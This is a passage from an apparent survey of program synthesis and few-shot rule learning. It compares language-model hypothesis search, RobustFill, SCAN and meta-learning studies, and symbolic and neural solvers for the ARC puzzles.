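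The count of five leaves out the data and computation behind each proposal. GPT-4 made each one after pretraining on a very large amount of text and code, and a single proposal takes far more arithmetic than a single step of MPL. Piriyakulkij and colleagues say that pretraining on human language gives the model some human priors, and that their system can't learn what the pretrained model does not already understand. The pretraining data replace the eight metaprimitives and most of the search, while the number of task examples stays the same.

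The model may have seen the rules in training. The benchmark is public, and reversing a list and finding its largest item are common exercises in introductory programming. Rule and colleagues tested Codex on newly generated examples and got similar results, which suggests that it had not memorised the benchmark's examples, but this doesn't show that the rules were new to it.

### More language models on the same rules

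In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, a later model in the same family, on the 100 rules. In their main method, GPT-4o writes 64 possible rules in English and condenses them into eight. It then writes eight programs for each and revises the failing ones up to three times. One trial can take 257 calls to the model.

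GPT-4o scored 48.7% when it proposed and checked many rules, close to people's 52.1%. When it had to write a program directly from the examples, it scored 35.9%, compared with 32.2% for Codex. Proposing and checking many rules therefore improved accuracy more than switching from Codex to GPT-4o did.

Proposing the right rule was the hard part. GPT-4o included a correct rule in English among the 64 it proposed in only 46.4% of trials, and it dropped about a quarter of the correct rules when it condensed the list. When a correct rule remained, the final program passed the test 95.9% of the time.

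The test was lenient because each trial has only one new input. Parab and colleagues used another language model to compare the programs that passed with the true rules, and it classified 45.4% of them as wrong. For example, one program might return the first three items of a list, while another cuts the list off after the first appearance of the third item's value. Their outputs differ only if that value is also the first or second item, so they agree on most inputs. Accuracy on single predictions can therefore overstate how many rules a person or model has found.

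The choice of language model also matters. In *Heuristic Classification of Thoughts Prompting (HCoT)* (2026), GPT-4o solved between 34.8% and 42.4% of the 250 rules, depending on the prompting method.

The best result with a DeepSeek model was 66.0%. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models can probably do better.

### FlashFill and RobustFill on spreadsheets

Text editing is a harder test for data-driven learning, because program search already had a successful product there in Excel's FlashFill.

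In *RobustFill*, Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) trained a recurrent network to write programs in a language similar to FlashFill's. They had only a few hundred real spreadsheet tasks, far too few to train on, so they generated random programs and random input strings and ran the programs to get the outputs. Training on 256 million programs with four examples each took about a day on two graphics processors. For a new task, the network writes up to 1,000 candidate programs. The system runs them on the examples and returns the most probable one that fits.

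Devlin and colleagues tested RobustFill on 205 real spreadsheet tasks, with four examples for each. A task counted as solved only if the program was right on all six further inputs. RobustFill and FlashFill each solved 92% of the tasks, compared with 34% for the previous best neural system.

FlashFill's engineers developed it on these same 205 tasks, so its score may overstate how well it does on others. RobustFill trained only on random programs, but Devlin and colleagues shaped the language it writes programs in by adding a text-extraction operation that about a fifth of the test tasks required.

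The experiment also separates the effect of writing programs from the effect of data. Devlin and colleagues trained a nearly identical network on the same random examples to write the output text directly. It solved 53% of the tasks, against 81% for the corresponding network that wrote programs. Most of this gap comes from running candidate programs on the four examples and rejecting those that fail. A directly predicted output for a new input can't be checked this way. When the program-writing network could offer only one candidate, it did about as well as the direct one.

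The direct network got some but not all of the six outputs right on 33% of the tasks, while the program-writing networks did so on less than 10%. Partial success is more useful for suggesting one cell at a time, but a program that is right or wrong throughout is preferable for a user who wants to fill a whole column without checking it.

### What a wrong example does

People make typing errors when they write examples, and one of Devlin and colleagues' examples turns "john Smith" into "Smith, Jhn". To simulate such errors, they inserted, deleted or replaced random characters in the examples. They also trained RobustFill on examples with errors and let it return the program whose outputs were closest to the examples, even if no program matched exactly. With typing errors in the examples, RobustFill solved 80% of the tasks and FlashFill 6%. Each wrong character lowered the neural networks'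 accuracy by about two percentage points, while one or two made FlashFill nearly useless.

FlashFill failed because it requires an exact fit, which program search does not need. The minimum description length principle lets a search treat a few mistakes as exceptions, and MPL and Fleet both score programs in ways that tolerate small errors.

A program searcher that tolerates random errors in its examples can still be misled by one badly placed error. In *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, Si and Zhang (2026) built a searcher in the style of FlashFill that returns the program with the fewest mismatches. Suppose a user wants first names and gives two examples, "Ada Lovelace" → "Ada" and "Grace Hopper" → "Grace". If somebody changes the second output to "Hopper", then "take the first word" and "take the second word" each fit one example, and the searcher may choose the wrong program.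 A random typo in "Grace" would hardly ever have this effect.

Si and Zhang picked eight tasks for their fragility. One well-chosen change to the examples always led to a wrong program on these tasks, while random typing errors did so in 10.3% of trials. More examples help, because a wrong program then has to match the right one on more of them. On one public benchmark, some tasks with three examples failed after one change and many failed after two. Tasks with five examples withstood every pair of changes that Si and Zhang tried, and began to fail after three changes.

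When a learner uses very few examples, each one strongly affects what it learns, a drawback that average accuracy doesn't show. A learner that needs a thousand examples is less sensitive to any one of them.

### Fine-tuning a language model on invented tasks

Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, tested language models on lists, text editing and drawing. The drawing tasks require a program that moves a pen to reproduce a given picture. Pretrained models did poorly when given only examples and no description in English, but fine-tuning, which means training them further on data for a particular kind of task, helped a great deal.

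Few large collections of code include typical inputs and outputs for each program, so Li and Ellis started with 50 solved list problems and 40 solved text problems. They had a language model write about 10,000 similar programs with inputs for each domain, and ran the programs to get correct outputs. They then trained DeepSeekCoder, a model already pretrained on source code, to write each program given only its inputs and outputs. DreamCoder's dreaming phase is similar, but it builds its invented programs from its own library.

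On Rule and colleagues' list rules, the fine-tuned model beat both GPT-4 and the best symbolic searcher. Li and Ellis tested it on 77 rules it had not trained on, giving it ten examples of each rule and checking the result on 54 further inputs, which is much stricter than checking on one. The model also solved all ten of the λ² problems that turn one list into another, including the doubling rule, though many of them were probably in its pretraining data.

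For text, Li and Ellis used 100 problems from a public Microsoft benchmark. The fine-tuned model solved 82%, and FlashFill, running in Excel, solved 33%. FlashFill had solved 92% of the earlier set, which shows how much a hand-made language depends on the tasks its designers had in mind. FlashFill can't express solutions to some of the new problems. One is to convert a US state's abbreviation to its full name, which the fine-tuned model did by writing out a table of states from its pretraining knowledge.

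The model solved 90% of the drawing test problems, more than DreamCoder, although it received each picture only as a grid of digits showing how dark each patch was. Its training set for drawing started with 200 solved problems and grew to 32,000.

The fine-tuned model almost never wrote a correct program at the first attempt, and needed tens or hundreds of attempts, each checked against the examples. This usually took a few minutes on a graphics processor, and is very little search compared with listing programs by length. Li and Ellis found that a program's length, which matters a great deal in Levin search, was a poor predictor of how many attempts the model needed. The probability that the model gave to the program after reading the examples was a better predictor.

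Fine-tuning did not make the model good at unfamiliar problems. A smaller version scored 76% on Microsoft's text problems when its training had started from other problems in the same set, but 59% when it had started from an easier set. Classical searchers don't depend on training problems in this way, but they depend just as much on the language their designers choose.

Li and Ellis narrowed the gap by letting the model practise on the new kind of problem without solutions. Whenever one of its programs fitted the examples, they used that program as a seed to invent more tasks and trained the model again. This raised accuracy by about ten percentage points or more in every domain, and roughly tripled the number of unfamiliar drawings it solved. The model learned to solve problems like those it had already managed occasionally, but still could not solve problems unlike any of these.

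### Do newer models still need the fine-tuning?

In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5, without fine-tuning, against current search tools. Each task comes with a formal specification of what a correct program must do for every input, so the tasks test the ability to find a program more than the ability to guess a rule from a few examples.

Of 148 problems, the search tool cvc5, successor to the competition winner CVC4, solved 137, and GPT-5 solved 143 with one attempt at each. Qwen, a smaller language model that anyone can download, solved 96, although it could try repeatedly for ten minutes. All but one of the problems were solved by at least one method. cvc5 averaged 1.8 seconds per solved problem on four ordinary processor cores, while GPT-5 averaged 28.7 seconds on much more powerful hardware.

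In another test, GPT-5 and a symbolic searcher called Cataclyst each completed 41 of 42 recursive functions from outlines with gaps, and they failed on different functions. MPL was weakest on recursion, but Cataclyst has a good deal of built-in knowledge because its users supply the outline of the recursion and the pieces that may fill the gaps.

### Which of the fitting programs is the right one?

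When there are few examples, a program can fit them all and still be wrong. Li and Ellis's model wrote a correct program for 88% of the text problems but answered only 82% correctly, because it sometimes returned a different program that also fitted the examples.

The ambiguity is worse with a single example. In one task from Playgol, a set of text-editing problems, "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" becomes "State: Minnesota". A program that takes the second word of the input fits this example. The same program turns "Princeton, New Jersey(NJ)" into "State: New".

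A spreadsheet usually contains the inputs that the user wants to process next, and these can reveal differences between programs that fit the same examples. In *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025) run all the fitting programs on those inputs and look for an input on which the programs disagree. A language model picks the most plausible of the competing outputs, and the system discards the programs that gave a different one. It repeats this until the remaining programs agree. The user supplies no more examples, but the method relies on the language model's background knowledge, for instance that New Jersey is a state and New is not.

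Alternatively, the system can ask the user questions. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026), a language model proposes programs, and the system groups those that behave alike on a sample of inputs. It then asks the user for the correct output on the input whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, and stops asking when one group has more than half of the probability.

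Suppose the right group starts with a probability of one in a thousand, and each answer rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities. Under Chan and Cotterell's bound, the system then needs at most nine questions. With random examples, the weighted Occam bound requires about 100 to guarantee an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence. The system that asks questions still needs a large sample of inputs to tell the groups apart, but the user has to supply outputs for only a few of them.

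On CodeARC, a benchmark of hidden Python functions, the method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language model working alone and used up to 10.5 fewer examples. Its weak point is the prior. If the language model gives a wrong group of programs more probability than the right group, and the two agree on every question asked, the method returns a wrong program. Chan and Cotterell found that poorly calibrated probabilities limited its accuracy.

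## Can a neural network be trained to learn rules from few examples?

The neural systems that did best on lists and text wrote programs, whereas a network that predicts outputs directly has to capture the rule in its weights. Researchers have argued for decades about whether networks can do this. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anybody who understands "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". A symbolic system has this ability by default, because it builds both sentences from the same parts with the same rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the design of a neural network does not guarantee it.

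### Familiar words in new commands

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) turned this argument into a test called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands in a simplified English of 13 words, and each command corresponds to exactly one sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turning left and then jumping, and "jump around left" means doing that four times. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat an action, and "and" and "after" join two commands.

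Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent network, each on 100,000 commands, many of them repeats. They then tested whether the networks could carry out commands left out of the training.

| Commands held back | Best configuration overall | Best configuration for this test |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Those that need 24 to 48 actions | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in combination with other words | 90.0% | 90.3% |
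| "Jump" in combination with other words | 0.08% | 1.2% |

On the random test, networks trained on only 4% of the commands, about 840, got 93% of the rest right. But even the 2% training set contained every test command that had no "and" or "after", so the networks could do well by joining halves they had already seen.

In the last two tests, the training set included the bare command "turn left" or "jump" many times, along with other verbs in every combination. The action for turning left also appears in the output of "walk left" and many other commands, so the networks had many examples of how to use it. The action for jumping appeared only after the bare command "jump". Adding eight combined commands with "jump" to the training set raised the score to 38%, and adding 32 raised it to 88%. A person who knows what "twice" means can follow "jump twice" without seeing any such examples.

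*Compositionality decomposed* describes follow-up tests that withheld some combinations of familiar words, such as "around right", from training. Networks did somewhat better on these but still did not learn the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. All these networks started from random weights, so they could learn how commands work only from SCAN. Lake and Baroni suggested that practice on many tasks with similar rules might help.

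### A network that writes the grammar

Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, gave a network that kind of practice, but had it write down the rules instead of carrying out the commands. Here are five of the fourteen rules in a grammar that their system found for SCAN:

```
jump        →  JUMP
left        →  LTURN
u v         →  [v] [u]
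u around v  →  [v] [u] [v] [u] [v] [u] [v] [u]
x twice     →  [x] [x]
```

The letters u and v each stand for a single word and x for any string of words. Brackets mean that the rules apply again to what is inside them. For "jump around left twice", the last rule first produces two copies of "jump around left". The fourth rule then turns each copy into four left turns, each followed by a jump. None of the rules with letters contains a particular verb, so the single example "jump" → JUMP is enough for every command about jumping. The rules also work for outputs of any length.

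Nye and colleagues trained the network for 48 hours on about nine million randomly generated grammars, each with 30 to 50 examples. For SCAN, they gave it 100 commands from the training set, and it proposed about 35 grammars a second. The system ran each grammar on these commands and stopped when one fitted them all. If none did within 20 seconds, it drew another 100 and tried again.

This method solved 100% of the test commands in all four versions of SCAN that Nye and colleagues tried, including the longer commands and "jump". The search took 34 to 75 seconds on average and tried about 1,300 to 3,000 grammars. It used between 144 and 209 examples on average, less than 2% of the training set. The method needed both the network and the search. Without search, the network's single most likely grammar scored 13.3% on the random test and at most 3.5% on the others. Plain enumeration, which tried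 about 1,000 grammars a second for three minutes, solved nothing.

Nye and colleagues helped the system, though, by designing the random grammars so that SCAN's own grammar was among the possibilities. This meant adding words that translate to nothing (like "turn") and a rule for swapping two neighbouring words. They also favoured short examples and examples containing "around" and "opposite". With a single fixed set of 100 examples and three minutes of search, the system still solved the longer commands perfectly, but its score on "jump" fell to 43%.

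They repeated the approach on number words. Given the words for the basic numbers and 30 further examples, the system correctly read every test number in Japanese, Italian and Korean, none of which had been used to design its training grammars. In Vietnamese it read only 70% correctly.

### Practice on 100,000 invented languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, returned to the problem without explicit rules. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains an ordinary Transformer with 1.4 million weights on 100,000 episodes. Each episode has its own small language, in which made-up words stand for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. In one language, "dax" means red, "lug" means blue, "dax fep" means red three times, and "dax kiki lug" means blue then red, because "kiki" swaps what comes before and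 after it.

The network receives 14 study examples and a new phrase as one input, and has to produce the right colours. It can't succeed by remembering what "dax" means, because the meaning changes from one episode to the next. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights, so the network had to work out each new language from its 14 examples alone.

Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a new language of the same kind. People produced exactly the right colours for 80.7% of the new phrases, and the network for 82.4%. On phrases whose outputs were longer than any in the study examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The average scores are close partly because of how the network was trained. Lake and Baroni had measured how often people made mistakes, and they replaced the correct answer with a typical human error in 20% of the training queries. When the best network gave its most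 probable answer instead of a random sample, it made no mistakes on this language. A Transformer trained only on the 14 examples got none of the phrases right.

For SCAN, Lake and Baroni made training episodes by shuffling the meanings of words like "jump" and "left" but not those of "twice" and "around". The error rate on "jump" fell from 99.27% to 0.22%, but on the longer commands it was still 100%. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, and that meta-learning alone doesn't enable a standard network to generalise beyond them.

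### How new were the new languages?

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found that 179 of the 200 validation languages use a set of rules that also occurs in training, if we ignore which word carries which meaning. Good scores on these 179 languages therefore show that the network can attach new words to familiar rules, but give little evidence about whether it can learn an unfamiliar rule.

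Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained the Transformer and obtained 95.2% on the same 200 languages. Its accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word phrases to 64.5% on eight-word phrases, the longest in training, and to 16.3% on nine-word phrases. Extra examples could also lower accuracy. After training with 15 study examples per language, the network got 88% of new phrases right when given 25 examples but only 41% when given 40. In a program search, by contrast, further correct examples can only eliminate wrong programs.

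Willkomm and colleagues' most telling test stays within the training range. It uses one word that swaps its two neighbours and another that keeps them in order. The study examples show what each word does and how the two combine. They asked the network for phrases that use the swapping word, then the order-keeping word, then the swapping word again. When they posed the inner and outer steps as separate questions, the network got both right in 98.8% of cases, but it never got the whole phrase right. Lake and Baroni's own condition predicts failure on longer phrases and on unfamiliar kinds of rule, but not this failure, because the lengths and both rules were familiar.

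Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the most systematic network that Lake and Baroni had released. They generated 100 new phrases in the language that people had learned and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours, which shouldn't affect a rule about arranging colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases and always wrong on 25. On one of the other 24, its accuracy was 62% when the study examples showed green only by itself, and 16% when they showed yellow only by itself.

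The training languages included words that repeat a colour two to eight times. The network could not learn a word that repeats it nine times, or one that leaves it unchanged. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although its training had included three and five repetitions. They expect that people would fill this gap easily, which is plausible, but nobody has tested this.

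Meta-learning also works on other kinds of material. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied it to small coloured grids, where an object's shape, its colour and a neighbouring object each determine one change, such as a rotation or a shift. The network had 5.7 million weights and trained on 82,908 generated episodes. From examples of single changes and pairs of changes, it could predict the result of three changes at once, including combinations never seen in training. It clearly outperformed GPT-4o and other general language models of the time. Willkomm and colleagues report that when Mondorf's team removed pairs of changes from training, accuracy on three changes at once fell from 87% to 21%.

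### What does the practice teach?

One explanation for the benefits of meta-learning is that a network learns a preference for simple rules from its training tasks. McCoy and Griffiths proposed this in 2023 for a different kind of meta-learning, in which training looks for starting weights that let a network learn a new task quickly by adjusting those weights on the task's examples. Their networks learned formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as the set ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on.

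In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) tested whether practice gives networks a preference for simplicity. They generated 5,000 formal languages and measured how many bits it takes to describe each one. Some LSTMs practised mostly on languages with short descriptions and others mostly on languages with longer ones. If practice did create a preference for simplicity, the second group should have learned new languages less well. The two groups did equally well, and both did much better than networks without practice. Goodale and colleagues acknowledge that the longer descriptions were only moderately long, so a stronger contrast might have made a difference.

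Goodale and colleagues then had networks practise on a single language, with the symbols reshuffled each time. Practice on abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc and so on helped as much as practice on all 5,000 languages, but practice on a, aa, aaa and so on hardly helped. Only the first of these languages requires a network to count the a's. The researchers therefore suggest that practice teaches mechanisms, such as a counter, that a network can reuse on later tasks.

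An LSTM can learn to count, and earlier work found counters inside trained LSTMs. A GRU, a simpler recurrent network, cannot learn to count in this way, and the GRUs gained nothing from the same practice. This difference is good evidence for the explanation, although Goodale and colleagues didn't look for counters inside their own networks. It also fits He and Wu's finding that a network with hand-built counters extrapolated to much longer strings. Practice on well-chosen tasks may be another way to give a network counters. These results don't concern the bias towards simple functions that networks have before training.

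### How far from its training can a network write programs?

A network that writes programs must also handle tasks unlike those it was trained on. With large language models, it is hard to measure how unlike they are, because outsiders seldom know what was in the training data. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided this problem by making all the data themselves. They listed every formula with one input and up to six operations from a set of nine, including addition, division, sine and square root. Removing duplicates and formulas that give no valid results left about seven million programs.

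One measure of the distance between two programs compares the structure of their formulas, and the other compares the shapes of their graphs. Each network was trained on a million programs. For each new program, it received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a formula that reproduced them all.

Networks trained on a varied mixture solved about 19% of new tasks at the first attempt and 47% within ten. Networks trained on programs chosen only for the variety of their graphs solved 30.5% of test programs chosen the same way, but about 10% of the other test sets.

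Voigt and colleagues then trained networks on the most typical 80% of programs and tested them on the rest. When they judged typicality by the graph, accuracy was 13.1% on both familiar and unusual programs. When they judged it by the structure of the formula, accuracy fell from 18.8% on familiar programs to 13.0% on unusual ones. The networks could produce unfamiliar behaviour from familiar structures, but had more trouble writing unfamiliar structures. Larger networks did better, but each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation by a similar factor, and the gap for unusual structures did not close.

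A thousand pairs are far more than are needed to identify one of seven million formulas, so the hard part of these tasks is finding the program. An exhaustive search would solve every task, because the test programs are all among the seven million. A trained network solves almost half with ten guesses. Training has therefore replaced a great deal of search, but less reliably where the programs look different.

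The study tested only networks with at most eight layers, and even its unusual formulas had no more than six operations. Voigt and colleagues did not let the networks reason in steps before answering, as current language models do. Their results don't show how well such models can generalise, and the modest drop on new structures is weak support for their view that Transformers fundamentally struggle with extrapolation.

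### Where the data went

Meta-learning reduces the number of task examples by moving most of the data to an earlier stage. The totals below count input-output pairs.

| System | Task examples | Background data | What people wrote by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks, on SCAN | About 17,000 | None | Nothing specific to SCAN |
| Nye and colleagues' system, on SCAN | 144 to 209 | 270 to 450 million | The form of the rules, and a generator that can produce SCAN's grammar |
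| Meta-learning for compositionality, on invented languages | 14 | 2.4 million | A generator of random grammars |
| Voigt and colleagues' networks | 1,000 | A billion | A language of formulas |

Nye and colleagues' network was trained on at least 10,000 times as many examples as there are commands in SCAN. These were easy to produce because a program generated the grammars, ran them and recorded the outputs. Training took two days on one graphics card. The same network can then learn any number of new languages from the family it was trained on, without repeating that training for each one.

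Training data are easy to generate only when somebody can write the generator, which requires knowing in advance what the new tasks will be like. The generator therefore supplies much of the knowledge about the tasks that a DSL gives a program searcher, and it limits what the network can learn in the same way. Every rule from Lake and Baroni's generator had two to eight items in its output, and a network trained on its languages could not learn to repeat a colour nine times.

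## How far do small solvers get on the ARC puzzles without large-scale training?

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that nobody could prepare for them in advance, for example by generating similar tasks to practise on. Every puzzle has its own rule, which assumes little beyond core knowledge.

### The puzzles and the test sets

An ARC puzzle consists of two to six pairs of input and output grids, and at least one further input whose output is missing. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts at each missing grid, and every cell has to be right. People spend a median of 2.3 minutes on an attempt, according to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026).

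The original collection, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), 400 are for training, 400 form a public evaluation set and 200 are hidden. The average Mechanical Turk worker solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder puzzles. People taking the test alone score 60% on average. The benchmark has three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can download the public evaluation set with its answers. Contestants never receive the semi-private set, but the organisers also use it to test commercial models, which run on other companies' computers. The organisers award prizes based on scores on the private set.

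Scores on the "public leaderboard" of Kaggle, the website that hosts the contest, come from the semi-private set (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2026, *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*). The puzzles in that set are hidden, whereas anyone can look up the answers to the similarly named public evaluation set.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, tried to make the three evaluation sets equally difficult, so that a score on one would predict the scores on the others. For example, the solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026), which is built on large language models, scored 76.11% on the public evaluation set and 72.9% on the semi-private set. The gap can be wider if a solver's designer has studied the public puzzles.

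The contest also gives each entry only 12 hours on a machine with four L4 graphics processors to solve 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes per puzzle. Entries have no internet access, so they can't call a commercial model.

### One puzzle as a program

Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, describe a puzzle in which grey lines divide a black grid into regions, each with a single coloured cell at its centre. The solver has to fill each region with a colour that depends on the colour of that cell. Blue gives pink, red gives orange, green gives cyan and yellow gives purple.

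The puzzle files store colours as digits, with 0 for black, 1 to 4 for blue, red, green and yellow, 5 for grey, and 6 to 9 for pink, orange, cyan and purple. Here is a smaller grid that follows the same rule:

```
input              output
0 0 0 5 0 0 0      6 6 6 5 7 7 7
0 1 0 5 0 2 0      6 6 6 5 7 7 7
0 0 0 5 0 0 0      6 6 6 5 7 7 7
5 5 5 5 5 5 5      5 5 5 5 5 5 5
0 0 0 5 0 0 0      8 8 8 5 9 9 9
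0 3 0 5 0 4 0      8 8 8 5 9 9 9
0 0 0 5 0 0 0      8 8 8 5 9 9 9
```

This program solves it:

```
for each region between the grey lines:
    c = the colour in the region that is not black
    fill the region with change(c)

change:  1 → 6,  2 → 7,  3 → 8,  4 → 9
```

If the language includes addition, a searcher can replace the table with the shorter "c + 5". A person who sees only colours would never find that version, because it depends on how the files number the colours. The two programs agree on these four colours, so the difference does no harm here.

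Another program that fits does without regions altogether. If we count rows and columns from zero, every cell of the output that isn't grey satisfies

```
output(r, s) = 5 + input(4 × ⌊r/4⌋ + 1,  4 × ⌊s/4⌋ + 1)
```

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This formula finds the centre of a region by arithmetic, so it works only when every region is three cells wide. On a grid with regions five cells wide it would copy the wrong cells. In a language with an operation for "region", the more general program is also the easier one to write, which is Chollet's reason for building in core knowledge.

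### Searching through chains of grid operations

Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed under the name icecuber, won the first ARC contest in 2020 with a program searcher that used no neural network. He solved many of the training puzzles by hand and turned the steps he needed into 42 functions, such as cutting a grid into its separate objects or mirroring it. Different settings of these functions gave him 142 operations. His program applied chains of up to four operations to the input grids, then layered the results until they reproduced the example outputs. It solved about 21% of the hidden puzzles, with three guesses allowed for each.

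There are about 2.9 million chains of three such operations, 407 million chains of four and 58 billion chains of five. A search can merge the many chains that produce the same grid, but this growth still explains why icecuber stopped at four.

Together, the entries to the 2020 contest solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute-force search, so many of the puzzles evidently had solutions short enough to find without much insight. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve, tested the puzzles on people, and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues add that each step often depends on the previous step's result, so a solver can't guess the final grid without carrying out every step. Icecuber's program scored 1.6% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2.

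Adding operations to a program search doesn't necessarily help. *NSA* (Batorski, Brinkmann and Swoboda, 2026) starts from ARGA, an earlier searcher that treats a grid as a network of connected objects. A program in ARGA's language selects objects by properties such as size or colour, then changes them. *NSA* adds 15 operations to the original 12, which raises the number of three-step sequences from 1,728 to 19,683 before counting the choice of objects. With 30 minutes per puzzle, the expanded search solved 6 of the 400 training puzzles, down from 50. Batorski and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger search space. But on the public evaluation set, the expanded search solved 22 puzzles, up from 9, so the new operations made some previously unsolved puzzles solvable.

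They then trained a network with 25.3 million weights to predict which operations a puzzle needs, so that the search could ignore the rest. For training data, they applied random programs to the input grids of real puzzles, producing 31,125 invented puzzles with known solutions. The guided search solved 48 training puzzles and 63 evaluation puzzles. When they also trained the network for each puzzle on 2,500 invented puzzles made from that puzzle's own inputs, it solved 78 and 75. The purely symbolic search programs in their comparison, which did not include icecuber's, solved between 6 and 26 evaluation puzzles.

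### AlexNot

Case and Danger's solver, AlexNot, also has no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, the equivalent of 16 of the 120 puzzles. The designers had removed the puzzles that brute force could solve, so this is a much better result than 13.33% would be on ARC-AGI-1.

AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses the examples. Its score takes account of both a program's errors and its complexity, as in the minimum description length principle. Suppose that, in the puzzle with grey lines, a candidate program has the right structure but its table has no entry for yellow, so it gets the nine cells of one region wrong. Correcting a cell means naming one of 49 positions and one of ten colours, which takes about nine bits, or about 80 bits for the region. Adding "yellow becomes purple" to the table takes fewer than seven bits, so the longer program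 gets a better score. An entry for a colour that never appears would make the score worse.

Unlike an exact test of whether a program fits, the score also gives credit for partial success, so AlexNot's evolutionary search can build on programs that are nearly right. Random changes alone would waste most of the effort, so hand-written pattern-matchers that express core knowledge guide the search. A pattern-matcher for this puzzle might look for lines of one colour that cross the whole grid and suggest splitting the grid there. AlexNot produces a range of programs weighted by how plausible they are, which is useful when a contest allows two attempts.

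The solver needs only 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which Case and Danger estimate costs $0.000035. All 240 hidden puzzles would take two hours on one processor core, but took less than five minutes on the many-core contest machine.

Case and Danger compare AlexNot's score with the 12.64% scored by the third-best entry in the 2025 contest. But that entry was tested on the private set, and AlexNot on puzzles with published answers. This difference matters more for hand-written knowledge than for most other methods, because someone who has seen the public puzzles can easily write pattern-matchers that suit them, even unintentionally. On hidden puzzles, Case and Danger report only the 31.53% that AlexNot reached on the Kaggle leaderboard when combined with a large pretrained network.

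### Objects as long lists of numbers

Joffe and Eliasmith's solver also searches for programs, but it represents objects as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. To describe a small blue object, it combines the vector for "colour" with the vector for "blue", combines "size" with "small" in the same way, and adds the two results. The combining operation, called binding, is reversible. Undoing the "colour" part gives the vector for "blue" plus some noise, which the solver removes by picking the most similar stored vector. Positions are also vectors, and binding two of them adds the positions together, so the solver can move an object three cells to the right in a single operation.

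This representation lets the solver compare objects by similarity and use that to guide its search through a hand-made language for objects. It also lets small neural networks learn from few examples, because the vectors already have a useful structure.

The first version of the solver solved 10.8% of the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and 3.0% of the public evaluation puzzles. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2026) describes a newer version that solved 13.5% and 3.5%. It needed far less search than brute force, which Joffe and Eliasmith say it outperformed by a factor of 235. Even with more efficient search, it missed more than 96% of the evaluation puzzles.

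The 2025 version scored 83.1% on one-dimensional puzzles, higher than GPT-4 and at a tiny fraction of the cost. The method therefore seems to work well when the rules are simple enough to express in its language.

### A network trained on a single puzzle

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a neural network that starts with random weights for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, including the test input but not the test output. It has 76,000 weights, about a hundredth as many as the next-smallest network discussed below.

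CompressARC trains a network to be a compressed description of the puzzle. The network generates the puzzle's grids from an internal code, and training reduces the estimated number of bits needed for that code and for correcting errors in the grids. Once the network can reproduce the known grids from a short description, Liao and Gu take the grid it generates in the missing place as the answer. The principle is the same as AlexNot's, but CompressARC has no list of candidate programs and instead adjusts its weights step by step, as in ordinary network training.

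CompressARC solved 139 of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles (34.75%) and 80 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles (20%). It scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC needs no background data, but it has a lot of built-in knowledge. Liao and Gu designed the network to handle a puzzle the same way when it is rotated, reflected or recoloured. They also added layers that pass information along rows, columns and diagonals, which helps with lines and with objects that move until they hit something. A standard network would have to learn all this from data.

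### Training on all the puzzles together

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2025, has 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer and some working numbers, and improves both by running the same small network over them many times. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) explains that this repetition lets TRM learn long sequences of operations with few weights.

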